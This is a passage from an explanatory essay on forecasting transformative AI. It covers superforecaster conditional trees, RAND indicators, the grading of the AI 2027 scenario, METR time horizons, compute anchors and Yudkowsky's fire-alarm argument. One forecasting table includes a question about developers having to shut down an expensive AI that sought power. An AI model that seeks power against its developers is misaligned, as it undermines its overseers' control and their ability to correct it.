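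Staff then turned the rough ideas into 75 yes-or-no questions, each with exact conditions for a yes. For example, a worry that AI might shut people out of public life became a list of things AI systems in some country might do by 2030, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters answered all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these answers, along with some rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to pick a smaller set of questions for closer study. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each of 13 interview questions and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts each answered three or six questions. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of extinction given a yes. The chance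 of extinction given a no can then be calculated.

McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. They measured uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory, instead of variance. By their measure the two signs in the table above would score about 10% and 16%, so the order is the same. Some of the actual scores were:

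| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of voting, banking, housing or similar, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that sought power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
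| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 (from Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If the two kinds were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in forty. Among questions with later dates, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the evidence that this was more than chance was weaker.

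This comparison somewhat favors the interviews. Most of the 13 questions had passed a filter based partly on quick ratings by the same superforecasters, whereas the researchers chose the others mainly for their popularity. The researchers also point out that people on forecasting sites often like a question because it matters in itself, rather than because it would help predict something else. The result is therefore good evidence that popular questions make poor indicators, but weaker evidence that an average expert interview produces good ones.

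Individual respondents also had a lot of influence. One superforecaster gave the event at the top of the table only a 0.5% chance, but said that it would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25%, while the other seven averaged about half a percent. The same answer would have scored only about 5% if measured by squared change, because entropy gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities. The top-ranked sign can therefore depend on the formula as well as on the forecasters.

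The scores can't be applied directly to transformative AI. On average, the superforecasters gave human-machine parity before 2040 a 53% chance, but reaching parity would hardly have changed their view of extinction. For someone forecasting transformative AI, parity would be close to the outcome itself.

The experts found questions about 2050 and 2070 about nine times as informative as questions about 2030, which is a more serious problem for early warning. Much of what would change their minds about extinction would arrive too late to help anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years. Experts also initially put the probability of extinction at 16.8% on average, while superforecasters put it at 0.25%. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that forecasters can find which branches produce such a disagreement by putting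 their own probabilities into someone else's tree.

So far these scores describe what people expect to think later. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the four most informative questions. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, once questions start to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. The question about revenue could provide an early test. The superforecasters gave a yes a 33% chance and expected it to multiply their probability of extinction by 2.5 on average.

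### Signs tied to disagreements

Another way to choose signs is to begin with people who already imagine different futures and find out where their expectations part. A question whose answer would change the view of at least one side is called a crux. Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review, link five kinds of indicator to the main disputes about AI:

| Kind of indicator | What to monitor | What it bears on |
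|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests designed so that memorising doesn't help | Whether current methods are enough |
| Automation of research and development | The share of AI research that AI does, and whether it contributes new directions | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity, and use beyond pilot projects | How quickly abilities change the economy |
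| Compute investment | The cost of training runs, and whether bigger ones still bring gains | Whether scaling has diminishing returns |
| Sensitive capabilities | Government tests of abilities that matter for national security | Whether knowledge is becoming practical capability |

The kinds of indicator are more useful in combination. If AI were doing most AI research but national productivity had barely moved, this would support the view that progress will be fast inside laboratories and change will be slow outside them. Either observation alone would fit several other views. The last row is more relevant to how dangerous AI is than to when it will transform society.

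Sarma and colleagues don't estimate how likely each sign would be under each view, so a reader learns which dispute a sign bears on but not how much to change their mind. Their account of where the signs stand now is less reliable than the links they draw between signs and disputes. Language models wrote most of the first draft, under the researchers' direction. The table puts AI well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, although an earlier chapter gives the best score as roughly 85%. Sarma and colleagues intend the table for regular assessment and are wary of using it as a set of tripwires.

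### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known scenario in the field and the most thoroughly checked. It describes how a fictional company, OpenBrain, might automate its own research and reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by the end of 2027. The team wrote the story one period at a time, threw it away, and wrote it again. They also included many numbers so that people could later compare the story with events.

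In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Their method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, and then check whether the world is roughly following it. If it is, they estimate how fast and move their forecast earlier or later to match.

The estimate of speed is based on a "pace of progress" multiplier for each numerical prediction. A value of 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. If a measure took nine months to reach a level that the scenario predicted it would reach in six, its pace would be 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories, such as compute, and combined the categories' averages. The result was between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the kind of average, and they summarised it as roughly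 65%.

Dividing a scenario's timeline by the multiplier gives new dates. In the scenario, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After adjusting for the slowdown they expected in the growth of compute and the number of human researchers, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

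Some of the predictions did better than others:

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

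The 65% figure depends on averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, most of which had grown on schedule, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, did not want compute to count for so much. That is a sensible reason, but the choice affects the forecast. The takeoff would begin around May 2027 at 84% and around April 2028 at 58%.

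The scenario's predictions were also not always clear. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error.

The prediction about uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research, did badly for a different reason. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the 17% score came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting level. AI Futures had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. So a low score can mean either that progress was slow or that the forecasters started with the wrong number.

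Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, also thought most of the story's descriptions of events were on pace. Several of these descriptions were easy tests. The two admit that one, about how companies train AI to follow written principles, was already true when they published it. The prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and would struggle to win wide use as personal assistants, was a better test.

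Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey designed to track something like the AI 2027 view of the world. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, its respondents, like AI 2027, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The scenario's mistake on SWE-bench was therefore common, and its revenue forecast was quite good.

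### The later revisions

The group has continued to check its forecasts periodically. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead announced tentative plans to revise their forecasts every quarter. In July they added a note to the February grading that put the pace at about 75%, based on new data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method. At 75%, AI would be able to replace a company's human programmers in mid-2027.

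Some of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from changes to the list of predictions rather than from faster AI progress. By August the forecasters had dropped the late-2025 compute predictions and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the large miss on SWE-bench. They had also begun to score uplift inside companies separately from uplift among the public. Updating the list is part of indications and warning, and old predictions do lose relevance. But without a score for the old list at the new date, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from these changes.

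The scenario's mid-2026 chapter was less accurate than its earlier ones. In it, China's government merges its AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. They called their prediction of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error, though they suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. A scenario can thus be nearly right about technology and wrong about politics, and a single measure of overall pace hides the difference. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's acceleration of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

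### Whether vivid scenarios seem too likely

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a scenario contains ten developments, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance. A reader who finds each step plausible may still think the ending is probable.

Kokotajlo and colleagues warned from the start that they were depicting one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Someone can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still expect to wait past 2030. They probably added the note because many readers had taken the title for a firm prediction.

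Thinking through scenarios may sway skilled forecasters too. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of their superforecasters to consider all 16 combinations of four warning signs. By then, two had roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction since the previous survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers think this could reflect either the events of the intervening months or the scenario exercise, but two people are too few to tell which.

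The same exercise helped guard against forecasters becoming too fond of one story. The 16 combinations covered every possibility and their probabilities had to add up to 100%, so giving more probability to one story meant taking it from another. Each person could also see what overall forecast their answers implied.

Defenders of scenarios can also reply that a scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. The blood at the field hospitals is a useful indicator even if the analysts think there is only a 5% chance of war. This is a strong defence of using scenarios to choose indicators, but it doesn't cover the use of a pace multiplier, which assumes that the world is on the scenario's path and measures only how quickly it is moving. If the pace had been 30%, the same arithmetic would have put the takeoff between early 2031 and mid-2034. The method treats slow progress only as a reason for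 a later date, not as evidence that the scenario is wrong.

The forecasters have to reach that conclusion at the earlier step, when they judge whether the world has taken a different course entirely. To judge this fairly they need a rival scenario, such as one in which AI becomes excellent at coding and then stalls for a decade. Rising revenue and bigger data centres in 2025 would have fitted this rival almost as well as AI 2027, so they were weak evidence for one over the other. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project itself thought it would be hard, even by the end of the year, to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

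The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) handles this better in one respect, because it states in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. That makes an awkward result harder to explain away later. The scorecard grades the 2024 essay of the same name, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

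### Signs that no scenario contains

Forecasters who look only for what they have imagined may overlook something more important. Grading forecasts can leave the same gap, because it checks only the predictions that were made and omits events that nobody predicted.

Interviews with experts reduce this problem. One of the researchers compared 31 ideas about alignment from the conditional-tree interviews with questions already on forecasting sites. Existing questions wholly or mostly covered only two of the ideas, and 17 were mostly or entirely new. But the interviewees were a fairly uniform group. The researchers found them through their funders and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction from AI above 10%. People who know one another and share a worry are likely to leave out some of the same futures. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to widen the range by giving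 thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

A forecaster can also reserve some probability for "none of these." Suppose two scenarios have a 45% chance each, which leaves 10% for "none of these." Something then happens that had a 5% chance under either scenario, and the forecaster guesses that it had a 30% chance if neither was right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "none of these" rises from 10% to 40%. The 30% is little better than a hunch, because nobody can say exactly what a future they haven't imagined would contain. Even so, a run of events that no scenario made likely is a good reason to stop adjusting the pace of the existing scenarios and write new ones. The new scenarios will need new signs, and if AI is advancing quickly, those signs may give much less lead time than the old ones were meant to.

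## The case for extrapolating compute and benchmark trends

Extrapolators can project a trend without a list of milestones or a detailed story about the next few years. The hardest part of the method is knowing what level of the trend matters.

### Temperature before bubbles

The best-known argument for this approach is Karnofsky's analogy of a pan of water that heats towards boiling without showing a bubble. Karnofsky finds the same pattern in climate science. Climatologists project greenhouse gas levels and calculate temperatures from those, so they expect far more warming by 2100 than recent temperatures or hurricane trends alone would suggest.

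In 2021, Karnofsky estimated when AI would be able to automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He gave this more than a 10% chance of happening by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He started from the view that such AI was in a sense inevitable if society and computing kept advancing, so he only had to estimate the timing. Someone who doubts that premise can accept the argument about water and still reject the dates.

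Karnofsky argued against waiting for symptoms because people can't tell how far along a symptom is. He wrote that AI might match the abilities of insects, then mice, then monkeys, then people, instead of progressing conveniently over several decades from a fourth-grade science exam to a fifth-grade one and eventually to Nobel-level research. In that case it might not match a fourth-grader until the very end, and anyone waiting for it to pass the exam would get almost no lead time. He had also often heard one AI researcher call a result huge while another called it a minor advance. He concluded that experts would fiercely dispute any scale of how impressive AI is, so nobody could extrapolate from it.

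### Biological anchors

*Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation a human brain performs and, from that, how much compute it might take to train a comparable AI. It then projected how much compute a developer could afford each year as chips became cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms became more efficient. In its model, transformative AI becomes likely around the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Because the required amount was so uncertain, the report gave a range of probabilities over many decades.

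According to Sarma and colleagues, Cotra's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was around 2050, with substantial probability in the 2030s and 2040s. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than she had assumed, and in 2022 she moved her dates earlier. By 2025, about five years after her original forecast, an analysis that put newer data into models of this kind gave a central estimate of around 2030.

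Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, but how much this changes the forecast date depends on how fast compute grows. Suppose two estimates of the required compute differ by a factor of 1,000. If training compute grows fivefold a year, close to the fourfold to sixfold rate that Sarma and colleagues report since 2010, the two dates are only about four years apart. If growth slows to a doubling every two and a half years, perhaps because budgets have stopped rising, they are 25 years apart. Fast growth therefore turns a large error in the required compute into a small error in the date. The forecast still assumes that brain-like amounts of compute would be enough, which Sarma and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated.

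### How METR fits a time horizon

Compute is an input, so a forecast based on it has to assume what capabilities the compute will produce. METR's time horizon measures what AI can do, in units that people understand. Karnofsky had considered whether AI might first manage anything a person can do in one second, then anything a person can do in ten, and thought that such a progression might be confusing to forecast. Forecasters now use this progression more than any other.

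METR starts with a set of tasks, mainly in software, and times skilled people doing them. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

Here *a* reflects the system's overall ability, and *b* is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it crosses 80%.

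Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Its odds are 1 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 (67%) at two hours, and 4 to 1 (80%) at one hour, so its 80% horizon is one hour. On an eight-hour task, it would succeed a third of the time.

METR then plots each system's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

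In a note on the measure's limitations, one of its main developers at METR (2026) explained that a four-hour horizon means an AI can replace about four hours of one person's continuous work half the time, usually much faster than the person would do it. People often misread the figure as meaning that the AI can work alone for four hours.

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, because early systems score near zero and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many of them into one long scale. Each AI system has a capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness. The expected score is

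1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

and a statistical fit finds the numbers that best match all the known scores. Take a benchmark with difficulty 140 and steepness 0.1. A system with a capability of 140 should score 50% on it, and one with a capability of 150 should score 73%. On a harder benchmark with difficulty 160 and the same steepness, the second system should score only 27%. Two systems that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as enough others took both.

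Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration in this index and several other measures, starting around the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The speed-up may be concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning (training by reward).

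The index covers more kinds of ability than METR's tasks, but its points don't correspond to any amount of work. A forecaster can project when AI will reach a given score without knowing what an AI with that score could do.

### From 27 hours to a working year

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Growth had already been speeding up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

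The time until the horizon reaches a chosen target is

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | 28 months | 55 months |

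At the recent rate, AI would complete half of month-long tasks by about September 2027 and half of year-long tasks by autumn 2028. At the older rate, with task length doubling every seven months, it would not complete half of year-long tasks until mid-2030.

The choice of rate has already mattered. In March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour, someone who assumed a seven-month doubling would have predicted about 7 hours for November 2026. They would not have expected 27 hours until around December 2027, about 13 months too late. That error is small compared with the shifts in Cotra's median, but large for a forecast made only 20 months ahead.

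A forecast from early 2026 did better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this a little because growth might have sped up. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November is close to her January figure. The new tasks make an exact comparison impossible, but the trend may have been a better guide than her reaction to one impressive model.

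METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because its older task set contained few very long tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable. For extrapolation, errors in the level of the horizon matter less than errors in its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the trend by about four months. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and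 asked METR for it.

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also levels off somewhere between a day and a year, the dates in the table are too late, and if it rises steeply there, they are too early.

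The shape of the curve is uncertain too. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several shapes to the same measurements and argues that the data can't show which is right. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working month in about 8.7 months, compared with 9.5 if the doubling time stayed constant. It would reach a working year in 17 months instead of 22, and within 36 months it would pass every finite length. Forecasters can therefore ignore the curve's shape over a few months, but not over several years.

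### What level would mean transformation

Nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to transform society, so forecasters usually choose a nearer milestone. The AI Futures Project uses the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo and colleagues define as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Extending the forecast from there to transformative AI requires further assumptions.

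In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was then using. In the same update, he moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the lower requirement may account for a third or more of the change. The exact share is uncertain because his model doesn't assume a constant doubling time. He made the cut because one model impressed him, and Karnofsky had hoped measurable trends would replace this kind of judgement.

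The 80% requirement adds a delay that the table leaves out. If 80% horizons are a quarter as long as 50% horizons, as in the example above, reaching a given length at 80% takes two more doublings, or about seven months. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. An error of that size would shift the projected date by about a year at the present rate.

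By August the forecasters thought the method had huge weaknesses. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they wrote that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

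This threshold matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only about four months. But the starting point now matters more. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as something like a lower bound on present uplift, and starting there would delay the milestone by nearly two years. The forecasters found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, though the three people using the methods differed more, with median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

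Data from inside companies raise another problem, because the work that AI does there is messier than METR's tasks. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. This suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours on OpenAI's research, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

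At 80% success the difference is larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates METR-style horizons for the companies' models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon on internal work would be about a year and a half behind the estimates. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, so the delay would keep growing.

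Naam's critics replied that the index may be a poor basis for the estimates, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last objection could matter a great deal at the 80% success level, because if one in four of the tasks researchers hand over has no solution, no AI could reach 80% at any task length. Even so, a forecaster who starts from 27 hours should say whether that figure refers to tests or to work.

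### RAND's ranking of signals

Sarma and colleagues' full ranking separates what extrapolators measure from what they conclude:

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in compute | High | Compute is necessary but not sufficient |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters may share biases |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New designs or training methods may break them |
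| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | No consensus, and it is unclear how fast AI will spread |

Scaling laws are the regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. The high rating for forecasts moving earlier is doubtful, because the ratings depend partly on how independent the signals are, and forecasters who all follow the same compute figures and METR charts will tend to move their dates together.

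Defenders of extrapolation can point to Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. Sarma and colleagues note that chipmakers used the law as a shared plan, and that Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." AI companies that plan around growth in compute may likewise keep that growth regular, as long as they can find the money and electricity.

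### Signs and trends compared

| | Chosen signs | Extrapolated trends |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead time** | Short if the sign is close to the outcome | Potentially decades |
| **Precision** | Often no date | A date, but only as good as the threshold |
| **Breaks in the trend** | A sign can reveal one, if somebody chose the right sign | The forecast fails until someone refits the line |
| **Judgement** | Needed to choose signs and link them to the outcome | Needed to choose the measure, the curve and the threshold |

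In 2020, none of the warning signs that Etzioni called canaries had appeared, so by his reasoning it was too early to worry. Cotra's model, published that year, gave substantial probability to transformative AI in the 2030s. If it does arrive then, extrapolation will have given more than a decade's notice, even though the model's median date will have been far too late. A government could have used that notice to start building expertise, but not to decide when a law should take effect.

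Extrapolating trends is least reliable when something changes the rate of progress. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, the most aggressive of the three forecasters' versions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from a METR assessment of Anthropic that the factor had reached 1.7. They treated this as evidence against their model, which was built from past trends, and started looking for what was wrong with it. The evidence came within three months of the forecast, from a symptom, AI's effect on the pace of research at one company.

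Forecasters learn little when a trend continues, because nearly everyone expected it to. Those who extrapolate should base their probability of transformative AI in the next few years mostly on where the trend is relative to the threshold, and shouldn't raise it every time a new data point fits the trend.

Extrapolating trends and mapping milestones both require judgement, but extrapolators can state theirs as a few numbers, and anyone who disagrees can change them and see how far the forecast date moves. The links in a map of milestones are harder to vary in this way. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted their maps to include how long each step would take. Trends could help estimate those times, but only for milestones that somebody can measure, and no trend line exists for some capabilities, such as positing unobservables.

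Forecasters who extrapolate trends also need evidence from outside the trend, because only that can show whether reaching a threshold has the consequences they expect. If the 3.6-month doubling continues, METR's 50% horizon will reach a working month around September 2027. If the horizon in OpenAI's own research grows at the same rate, it will rise from about three hours to about 18 by then, and agents will finish roughly half of two-day research tasks without help. A forecaster can record that prediction now. If METR's horizon reaches a month on schedule but agents at OpenAI still fail most two-day tasks, the forecaster will need a new threshold even though the trend continued.

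## The case that no sign will bring a timely response

Mapping milestones, writing scenarios and extrapolating trends can each produce a warning, but a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people would not act in time on warnings of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all mental work. Many researchers thought AGI was too distant for safety work to be useful yet, and assumed they could start when it was closer. Yudkowsky replied that nothing short of AGI itself would make it clear to everyone that it was time to start.

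### The smoke-filled room

The argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

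If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and decided independently, at least one would report it in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of groups. In the experiment, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, or 38%. Students deciding independently would match that rate if each had about a 15% chance of reporting the smoke, so being in a group made a student roughly a fifth as likely to report it. Eight groups is a small sample, but a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

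Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless, so each person acts calm while glancing at others who are doing the same. A fire alarm ends this, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. Everyone knows that the others hear the alarm too, and this common knowledge lets anyone leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but none that would create this common knowledge.

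This argument combines two independent claims: that experts will not agree on what a sign means, and that people will not act even if experts do agree. The smoke experiment is better evidence for disagreement than for inaction. Grace (2021), in a reply written for the research group AI Impacts, notes that students who stayed in the room tended to say they had thought it wasn't smoke. Darley and Latané themselves leaned towards the view that people who see others relaxed fail to recognise a danger.

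### Why experts may not agree on a sign

The first impressive things AI does will tend to be tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so an early success may mean only that the task was easier than people thought. Chess was one of these tasks, and observers therefore learned more about chess than about AI when computers won at it. Yudkowsky took the Go program AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were more general, but he accepted that anyone could argue that Go had turned out to be easy too.

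People close to a breakthrough can also fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These famous examples were picked because the predictions were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often leading researchers make such mistakes. But they do show that a breakthrough can be two years away when an expert sincerely believes it will take fifty.

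Yudkowsky once asked a conference panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive thing that AI would definitely not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One chose Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. AI was then scoring 50% to 60% on these, and the panellist was confident that it would not reach 80% or 90%. Within months a new system scored about 70%, which was still consistent with the prediction. Yudkowsky thought the panel's hesitation showed that its confidence about the distant future did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

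He expected forecasters to remain about this uncertain until very near the end. Similarly, someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should always expect 20 more rolls, even after fifty failures or just before the roll that ends the game. If AGI depends on an unknown number of insights that arrive unpredictably, a forecast might also hardly change as AGI approaches.

Extrapolators think progress toward transformative AI can be measured along the way, like the temperature of the water in Karnofsky's pan. METR's time horizons rose from about one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, which is hard to reconcile with the view that there is no sign of transformative AI getting closer. But extrapolators don't know what level of capability would be transformative, so a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim still holds. Experts can agree that AI is advancing quickly and still disagree about how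 far it has to go.

Yudkowsky imagined sceptics objecting, even as AGI drew near, that no AI could hold a sensible conversation or write a computer science paper. AI now converses fluently and proves new theorems, yet forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree widely about when it will outdo every human expert. Sarma and colleagues find that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic estimates has narrowed, but they also report the objection that AGI is not a coherent threshold. If that objection is right, no sign could settle whether AGI was near.

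### Why people might not act anyway

Yudkowsky expects inaction mostly because of his experience with institutions and donors. In his institute's early years, people who planned to donate "next year" had often postponed it again when that year came. He also argued that an organisation competent enough to respond well to a shock would usually have avoided the mistake that the shock exposed. A government that ignores a danger thirty years away is therefore unlikely to handle it skilfully when it is five years away.

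He proposed a way for people to check their own motives. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, but feels too unsure to support a policy. The check is to imagine that everyone else gives the same 50% and agrees that the policy is right at that probability. If their reluctance disappears, it wasn't caused by uncertainty about the date. The check can expose embarrassment, but it doesn't show that the policy is good, since other people's agreement might be reassuring because it is evidence.

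### Alarms that people ignore and alarms that people build

Grace agreed with about half of this but rejected its account of fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm ringing, people sitting with calm actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily once a person in a vest told them to. The rerun is weaker evidence about groups without actors, but it shows that an alarm doesn't reliably free people from the influence of those around them.

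When fire alarms work, common knowledge may have little to do with it. They wake people who are asleep and give nervous people something to point to other than their own judgement. In schools and offices, they also invoke an authority that expects everyone to leave, and the noise is unpleasant enough to drive people out. Several of these effects can be partial. For example, someone worried about AI can cite a survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, which is less embarrassing than admitting fear.

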